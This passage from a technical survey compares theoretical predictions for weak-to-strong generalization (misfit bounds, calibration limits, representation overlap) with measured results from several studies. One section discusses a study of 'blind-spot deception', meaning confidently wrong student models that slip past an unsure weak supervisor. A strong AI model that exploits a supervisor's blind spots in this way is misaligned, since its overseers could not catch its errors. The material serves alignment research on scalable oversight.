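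A third test, on production data, points the same way. The method treats each weak label as unreliable evidence and combines it with the strong model's own preference, using Bayes' rule. Suppose the supervisor prefers response B and is right 60% of the time on similar examples. If the strong model gives A a probability of 0.8, the odds in favour of A are

(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 2.67

or a probability of 0.73, so the method overrules the supervisor. If the strong model gives A only 0.52, the combined probability is 0.42 and the weak label stands. Trained on these combined labels, the student reached a PGR of 0.78 on the original chat task. The method gave Claude Sonnet 4 no clear improvement, because the model's initial preferences between production responses were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to bring out what the model knew, since they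 only asked it to choose A or B in a single token. Letting it reason first might have produced stronger preferences.

### Predictions made in advance

In 2023, no theory predicted the differences between the three kinds of task. The theorems about weak-to-strong gains date from 2024 onwards, and none of them predicts a task's PGR from its description. The explanations above for chess and reward modelling were all proposed after the results were known.

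Burns and colleagues made two narrower predictions before seeing the results. They expected intermediate models to help in chess because small steps had worked better there than large ones, and unsupervised fine-tuning to help in reward modelling because they thought the task was not prominent enough in the student's representation. Both predictions were right about the direction of the effect but did not specify its size, and neither followed from a theorem. The overlap theory also correctly predicted whether changing a dataset would raise or lower the student's accuracy.

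The similarity measure of Goel and colleagues comes closest to forecasting the gain on a new task, since it requires only the two models' answers before weak training and a set of questions with known answers. They presented it as a partial answer to why gains vary, a question left open in 2023. But they tested it only on 15 yes/no language tasks, and they calculated its correlation with the gain after the training runs. Nobody seems to have used it to predict the gain on another kind of task, such as chess.

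*Accuracy Is Not Value* proves that, even for linear students, no general method can predict whether a student will outperform its supervisor without some information about the true answers. For example, suppose *u*, *z* and *v* are independent coin tosses worth +1 or −1. The supervisor answers 2*u* + *z* + *v*, but the student can represent only *u* and *z*, so it learns 2*u* + *z*. Dropping *v* removes something correct if the true answer is *u*/2 + *v*, making the student's squared error 1 higher than the supervisor's, but it removes a mistake if the true answer is −*u*/2 − *v*, making the student's error 3 lower. The inputs, the weak labels and the trained student are the same in both cases.

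For a single supervisor *w*, a linear student *s* and a target *g*, the gain is

average of w² − average of s² − 2 × average of g(w − s)

Unlabelled data is enough to calculate the first two terms. The third is a single average, which can be estimated from a random sample of true labels. But if people can label only the easy inputs, the sample isn't random and the estimate may be wrong.

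## Predicted and measured gains on language models

Several of the theories give a formula for the gain or the student's error, and researchers have compared some of these with measurements. A formula can succeed at three levels: it can predict the sign of the gain (whether the student beats its supervisor), rank different pairs of models, or predict the gain's size.

A forecast can succeed at one level and fail at another. If three model pairs have gains of 2, 5 and 9 points, a forecast of 20, 30 and 40 gets the signs and the ranking right but is useless as an estimate of size. The sign is often the easiest to predict. Burns and colleagues found a gain in nearly every setting they tried, so always predicting a gain would have been right almost every time.

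Most of the tests below kept the models' features frozen. Only two clearly trained every weight, and neither compared a predicted gain with a measured one.

### Misfit and gain in regression

For numerical answers, the theorem of Charikar and colleagues predicts that

d(w, g) − d(s, g) ≥ d(s, w)

The left side is the gain and the right side is the misfit. For a linear probe with unrestricted weights, the two should be equal if the theorem's assumptions hold.

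One test of the predicted gain used three chemistry datasets (ESOL, FreeSolv and Lipop), where the task is to predict a property of a molecule, such as its solubility. The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer transformer with 768 features, pretrained on molecules for 100 passes. The supervisors had two layers and between 8 and 96 features, and were pretrained for only two passes. All the models kept their features frozen and learned a new linear layer. The measured gain was close to the misfit.

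Two text tasks gave similar plots. In one, a 110-million-parameter BERT model learned from the labels of smaller BERT models to score essays by English learners on six criteria, such as grammar and vocabulary. In the other, a 335-million-parameter version of CamemBERT, a French model, learned from the labels of other French models to rate reviews of public services. Charikar and colleagues describe the results as largely following the same trend but give no numerical measure of the fit.

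Their synthetic experiments show that a given misfit can indicate a gain or an equally large loss, depending on which model has the better features. When they swapped the two networks, so that the one with better features supervised the one with worse features, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. The same happened with the original roles when they cut the pretraining data from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each to 5 tasks with 250 each, which left the eight-layer student with worse features than its two-layer supervisor.

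We can calculate the discrepancy for a linear probe with unlimited data. Let *P(g)* and *P(w)* be the functions closest to the target and to the supervisor that the student can express. Then

misfit − gain = 2 × average of (g − P(g))(w − P(w))

The difference between the misfit and the gain is zero if the student can express the target. If the supervisor's errors are unrelated to the part of the target that the student misses, the difference is 2*ε*, where *ε* is the error that would remain after perfect training on true labels. In the swapped experiment, the supervisor *w* was almost perfect, and so close to the target *g*. The misfit was then about *ε* and the gain about −*ε*.

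### Choosing a supervisor

Charikar and colleagues also proposed a rule for choosing among several supervisors. The rule is to train a student on each supervisor's labels, subtract the student's misfit from the supervisor's error, and keep the student with the smallest difference. According to the theorem, this difference is an upper bound on the student's error.

They tried the rule with eight supervisors per dataset and averaged the results over three ways of splitting the data. The next table compares the rule to choosing the supervisor that has the most features. The rank correlations, calculated from their published averages, measure how well each method orders the eight students by true error. A value of 1 means a perfect ordering.

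| | Lipop | ESOL | FreeSolv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor chosen by the rule | 96 features | 96 features | 32 features |
| Error of that student | 1.07 | 1.39 | 5.00 |
| Error with the 96-feature supervisor | 1.07 | 1.39 | 4.78 |
| Lowest error of any student | 1.07 | 1.39 | 3.84 |
| Rank correlation, rule | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Rank correlation, number of features | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The rule identified the best student on Lipop and ESOL but not on FreeSolv. Choosing the supervisor with the most features would have done as well on the first two datasets and slightly better on FreeSolv. Ranking by number of features also ordered the students better on two of the three datasets. These comparisons are rough because there were only eight supervisors and the results differed widely between splits, especially on FreeSolv. Still, they give little reason to think that the misfit adds much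 to a guess based on the supervisor's size.

The limits were too low. On ESOL, the limit for the best student was −0.89, but the student's true error was 1.39, so the misfit exceeded the gain by 2.28. The average misfit exceeded the average gain for all 24 combinations of dataset and supervisor, by 0.04 to 0.17 on Lipop but by up to 3.4 on ESOL and 6.5 on FreeSolv.

Charikar and colleagues attribute the negative limits to the error terms in their second theorem, which covers unreachable targets and finite samples. Sample size probably matters a lot, because the student's linear layer has 768 weights, while ESOL has only about 1,100 molecules and FreeSolv about 640, compared with 4,200 for Lipop. An unreachable target could also contribute, but subtracting a constant 2*ε* would not correct the predictions. The student had the same features throughout, so *ε* was the same for every supervisor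 on a dataset, but the excess varied widely.

The rule also has limited practical use, because calculating the supervisor's error requires true labels, and anyone who has a suitable set of them can measure each student's error directly. The rule would mainly be useful if someone had already measured the supervisors' errors and no longer had the true labels.

### Classification with 100 heads

For classification, Mulgund and Pabbaraju predict that cross-entropy falls by at least KL(*s* ‖ *w*), apart from an error term that shrinks as the number of averaged classifiers grows. They tested this on BoolQ, SciQ, CosmosQA and Amazon reviews, with GPT-2 as the supervisor and GPT-2 medium, large and XL as students. Each student was an average of 100 linear heads on frozen features, trained with the reversed loss that the theorem requires.

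As predicted, every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor. The predicted ranking was also correct on all four datasets, with larger students having a larger misfit and a lower test loss. Accuracy rose or stayed level with student size on every dataset except BoolQ.

In theory, the gain should have been at least as large as the misfit, but the misfit was consistently larger. Increasing the number of heads from 1 to 100 reduced the discrepancy on every text dataset, but adding heads beyond a certain point helped little, so the number of heads explains only part of the discrepancy.

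Mulgund and Pabbaraju suggest that the remaining discrepancy between gain and misfit comes largely from a lack of realizability, because even students trained on true labels had a substantial test loss. To check this, they replaced the true answers in the test with the predictions of the best strong model trained on true labels. Gain and misfit then agreed much better.

This supports their diagnosis, but it is weak evidence that the theorem describes the real task. With squared error, a linear student is the projection of its supervisor. If we score both models against any function the student can express, the gain equals the misfit exactly, even if that function is unrelated to the truth. The modified test therefore mainly checks whether training came close to the minimum. It also requires a model trained on true labels, which wouldn't exist in real weak supervision.

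### Limits on classification error and calibration

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derived limits on the student's error in both directions without assuming convexity:

supervisor's error − C√misfit ≤ student's error ≤ supervisor's error + C√misfit

Here the errors are KL divergences from the true answers, and the misfit is KL(*w* ‖ *s*), the quantity that ordinary training minimizes. The lower limit implies that a student can't improve much while staying very close to its supervisor. But the formula also allows the student to get worse by as much as it could improve, so it can't predict which will happen.

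The theorem doesn't give a usable size for the gain either, because it leaves the constant *C* unspecified. For yes/no tasks where every predicted probability is at least *γ*, a standard argument gives *C* = 1/(√2*γ*). If *γ* is 0.1, *C* is about 7, and a misfit of only 0.01 allows the student's error to differ from the supervisor's by 0.7 in either direction. Always answering "50%" gives an error of at most 0.69, so limits this wide are almost meaningless.

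The other prediction concerns calibration. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy at that level of confidence. For yes/no tasks, the paper's formula becomes

|student's ECE − supervisor's ECE| ≤ √(1 − e^{−misfit})

This formula has no unknown constant, but it is also loose. GPT-2 had an ECE of 0.042 in the paper's experiments. With that ECE and a misfit of 0.05, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.26 on the student's ECE.

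The formula can also fail. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common and the supervisor is perfectly calibrated because it always gives "yes" a probability of 50%. A student gives "yes" 51% when the correct answer is "yes" and 49% when it is "no". The misfit is about 0.0002, so the formula limits the student's ECE to about 0.014. But the student is always right and only 51% confident, so its ECE is 0.49. The result therefore needs a further assumption that rules out such students.

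The language-model experiments used GPT-2 and Pythia models and a dataset of harmless and harmful responses, with 4,000 examples each for true labels, weak labels and testing. After one pass over the data, a given student was more accurate when its supervisor was more capable, as the limits on error suggest. As supervisors became more capable, the student's expected calibration error (ECE) first fell and then rose. Yao, Yang and colleagues see this as a possible trade-off between the supervisor's calibration and the student's disagreement with it.

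Longer training brought the students' accuracy and ECE closer to their supervisors', as both formulas predict when misfit falls. But GPT-2 XL eventually lost its whole gain in accuracy and became less accurate than the GPT-2 model that supervised it (90.95%). The limits on error allow this, and the misfit theorem doesn't directly rule it out because it concerns loss.

These results support the direction of the predictions but don't test the formulas numerically. It is also unclear whether the results apply to full fine-tuning, because the training description doesn't say whether every weight changed, although the learning rate of 0.00001 suggests so.

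### A prediction from representations alone

Xue and colleagues proposed a measure of how much of what the supervisor can't learn is learnable by the student. Computing it requires neither true labels nor weak-to-strong training.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Run both pretrained models on the same *n* unlabelled inputs and record their representations.
2. Keep only the parts of each representation that vary most between inputs.
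3. For each model, form the matrix *K* of inner products between the inputs' representations, divided by *n*, and calculate *P* = *K*(*K* + *βI*)⁻¹.
4. Calculate the size of *P_s*(*I* − *P_w*), where *P_s* belongs to the student and *P_w* to the supervisor.

*P* takes a list of labels and returns roughly the part that the model can learn, where *β* represents the effect of regularization. *I* − *P_w* gives the part that the supervisor misses, and *P_s* then gives the part of that error that the student can learn. The size in the last step is the largest factor by which applying *I* − *P_w* and then *P_s* can stretch any list of labels. The smaller it is, the closer the student should come to its strong ceiling.

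In one of their examples, where the labels are known, the student has a feature equal to the true answer, which has a variance of 1. The supervisor's best feature has a squared correlation of 0.6 with the true answer. Both models also have many weak features that contain only noise. The supervisor's error is then about 0.4, and the theory predicts a student error of 0.4² = 0.16.

The student uses the noise features to fit its weak labels almost perfectly, yet it still reaches this error. Its misfit is close to zero on the training inputs but 0.24 on new inputs, the same as the gain. Anyone using misfit as a predictor has to measure it on inputs the student hasn't trained on.

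The calculation is less precise without labels. In this example, the label-free quantity limits the student's error only to 0.4, the same as the supervisor's, so it doesn't guarantee a gain. A second version applies *P_s* twice and gives the correct 0.16, but it also uses the error of the strong ceiling model, which can't be measured without true labels. If that error were 0.01 instead of 0, the second version would limit the gap between the student's predictions and the ceiling model's to (0.4 + 0.1)² = 0.25.

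Xue and colleagues therefore used the label-free quantity only to predict trends, in three sets of experiments.

| Student | Supervisors | Tasks | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Molecular properties | Linear layer only |
| NV-Embed-v2, a text-embedding model | 22 other embedding models | Language | Output layer only |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Language | All |

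The quantity correlated strongly with the student's error in all three sets of experiments. In the chemistry experiments, it also distinguished between supervisors more finely than model size did. The Qwen experiment is the best evidence that a prediction based on frozen features can hold after full fine-tuning, because Xue and colleagues calculated the quantity from the pretrained models, before fine-tuning changed the models' representations.

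The result held for Qwen only when Xue and colleagues used activations from all the layers, which they describe as a proof of concept. Representations from the last layer, which worked in the other two experiments, gave worse results. The calculation also has two adjustable settings, one for how much of the representation to keep and one for *β*. Researchers would have to fix both in advance to make a real forecast.

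Each experiment also kept the student fixed and varied only the supervisor, so the results don't show whether the quantity can predict which of several students will do best. The quantity predicts the student's error, not whether the student will beat its supervisor, and ranking pairs by error can give a different order from ranking them by gain. Suppose one supervisor has an error of 0.40 and its student 0.30, while another has an error of 0.20 and its student 0.18. The second student has the lower error, but its gain is only 0.02, compared with 0.10 for the first.

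Part of the correlation may arise because better supervisors produce better students. A stricter test would be to check whether the quantity still predicts the student's error after controlling for the supervisor's error. Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy in a similar way when they studied shared mistakes, and their correlation became much weaker.

### Confident failures after reinforcement learning

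Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, trained all the weights of a 3-billion-parameter Llama supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter Llama student. The supervisor learned from human preferences between pairs of responses, then labelled new pairs for the student. Each model learned either by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses or by reinforcement learning with a reward model. The four combinations of methods and two datasets of preferences about harmful content gave eight settings.

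Their limit on the student's error is

student's error ≤ (√supervisor's error + √misfit)²

This bound on the student's error follows from the triangle inequality and holds for any two models. It is never lower than the supervisor's error, so it can't predict a gain. For a supervisor error of 0.25 and a misfit of 0.10, the bound is 0.67, whereas Charikar and colleagues' theorem would give 0.15.

Osooli and colleagues were mainly interested in which parts of the limit would track a particular kind of failure. They split the misfit into

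(difference in average confidence)² + student's variance + supervisor's variance − 2 × covariance

where the variances measure how much each model's confidence varies and the covariance measures how far the two models' confidence varies together. The failures were cases where the student was confidently wrong and the supervisor was unsure. More precisely, the student gave the response that people preferred a confidence below 25%, while the supervisor gave it between 25% and 75%. The paper calls this "blind-spot deception", but the measure doesn't require any intent to deceive.

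| Quantity | Rank correlation with the share of errors that were such failures | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Student's variance | 0.93 | 0.001 |
| Limit on the student's error | 0.83 | 0.010 |
| Covariance of student and supervisor | 0.60 | 0.120 |

The correlation for the student's variance remained at 0.89 without the most extreme setting. But it may partly follow from the definitions. A student whose confidence always stays near 50% can't be confidently wrong, so more variable confidence gives more opportunity for these failures.

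There were exceptions. On one dataset, the failure share was 4% in the setting with the highest limit and 16% in a setting with a lower limit. When the student learned by reinforcement learning, a supervisor trained the same way led to more failures than a fine-tuned supervisor on one dataset and fewer on the other.

We can also calculate the misfit from the published components. Its rank correlation with the failures is 0.83, the same as for the full limit. In Charikar and colleagues' theorem, a larger misfit guarantees a larger gain, but here it went with more confident failures. Both can be true, because a student could make fewer errors overall while more of them were confident. Still, someone who took a high misfit as a good sign could miss these failures.

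The experiment can't settle how misfit relates to the gain, because the students hardly did better than chance. The published error counts imply that they chose the preferred response in 44% to 53% of 5,000 test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The most accurate student also had the largest share of blind-spot failures. Part of the problem may be that the team inferred each model's preference by comparing the average log-probability per token of the two responses, which may not reflect what the model learned about which response is better.

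Osooli and colleagues also used the supervisor's own confidence in the response that people preferred in place of the true reward, so the limit isn't based on measured errors. They describe their results as exploratory and didn't test whether reducing the student's variance would prevent failures.

### Testing the size of the gain under full fine-tuning

No one seems to have published a direct test of the misfit theorem on fully fine-tuned language models, though one would be fairly easy. The standard experiment produces a supervisor and a fully fine-tuned student and scores both on the same test set with true labels. For each yes/no question, we could record the two predicted probabilities and the true answer as 0 or 1. The average squared differences between these numbers would give the misfit and the gain. Repeating this for many tasks and pairs of models would show how often the gain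 is at least as large as the misfit.

The test should include pairs with no gain, since otherwise predicting the sign of the gain is too easy. It should also compare the misfit with simpler predictors, such as the supervisor's accuracy and the difference in model size. Checking the prediction on several copies of the student saved during training would show whether it improves as training approaches the minimum that the theorem assumes.

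The averaged bound of Xu and colleagues may be a better candidate for full fine-tuning, because it requires neither convexity nor realizability. For squared error, provided that the misfit is at most twice the supervisor's error, it guarantees a gain if the root-mean-square distance between the student and the average of its possible supervisors is below

misfit / (2 × √supervisor's error)

For a supervisor error of 0.25 and a misfit of 0.10, this threshold is 0.1. Xu and colleagues suggest approximating the average with a group of supervisors. An experimenter could train ten supervisors on different samples, average their predictions and check whether students below the threshold improve. The check would also need several students, because the guarantee concerns an average over training runs.

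### Results so far

| Prediction | Result with frozen features | Result with full fine-tuning | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain is at least the misfit, squared error (Charikar and colleagues) | Close in plots for molecules and text; average misfit larger than average gain in all 24 chemistry comparisons | Untested | Size roughly right in some cases; sign depends on the student having better features |
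| The lowest supervisor error minus misfit identifies the best student (Charikar and colleagues) | Right on Lipop and ESOL, wrong on FreeSolv | Untested | No clear advantage over choosing the largest supervisor |
| Gain in cross-entropy is at least the misfit, with 100 heads (Mulgund and Pabbaraju) | Sign and ranking right on four text datasets; predicted size too large | Untested | Supported for sign and ranking only |
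| Student's error is within C√misfit of the supervisor's (Yao, Yang and colleagues) | Size untested | Size untested; trends agree, but it is unclear which weights changed | Can't predict the sign |
| Misfit limits the change in calibration (Yao, Yang and colleagues) | Size untested | Size untested; trends agree, but it is unclear which weights changed | Fails in some cases without a further assumption |
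| Overlap of representations predicts the student's error (Xue and colleagues) | Strong correlation for molecules and text | Strong correlation for Qwen-7B with 28 supervisors | Supported for ranking supervisors; sign and size of the gain untested |
| Student's error is at most (√supervisor's error + √misfit)² (Osooli and colleagues) | Untested | Limit correlates with confident failures in eight settings; not compared with measured error | True of any two models, but can't predict a gain |
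| Gain is at least the misfit minus an error term, averaged over training runs (Xu and colleagues) | Size untested | Untested | Error term hard to measure |
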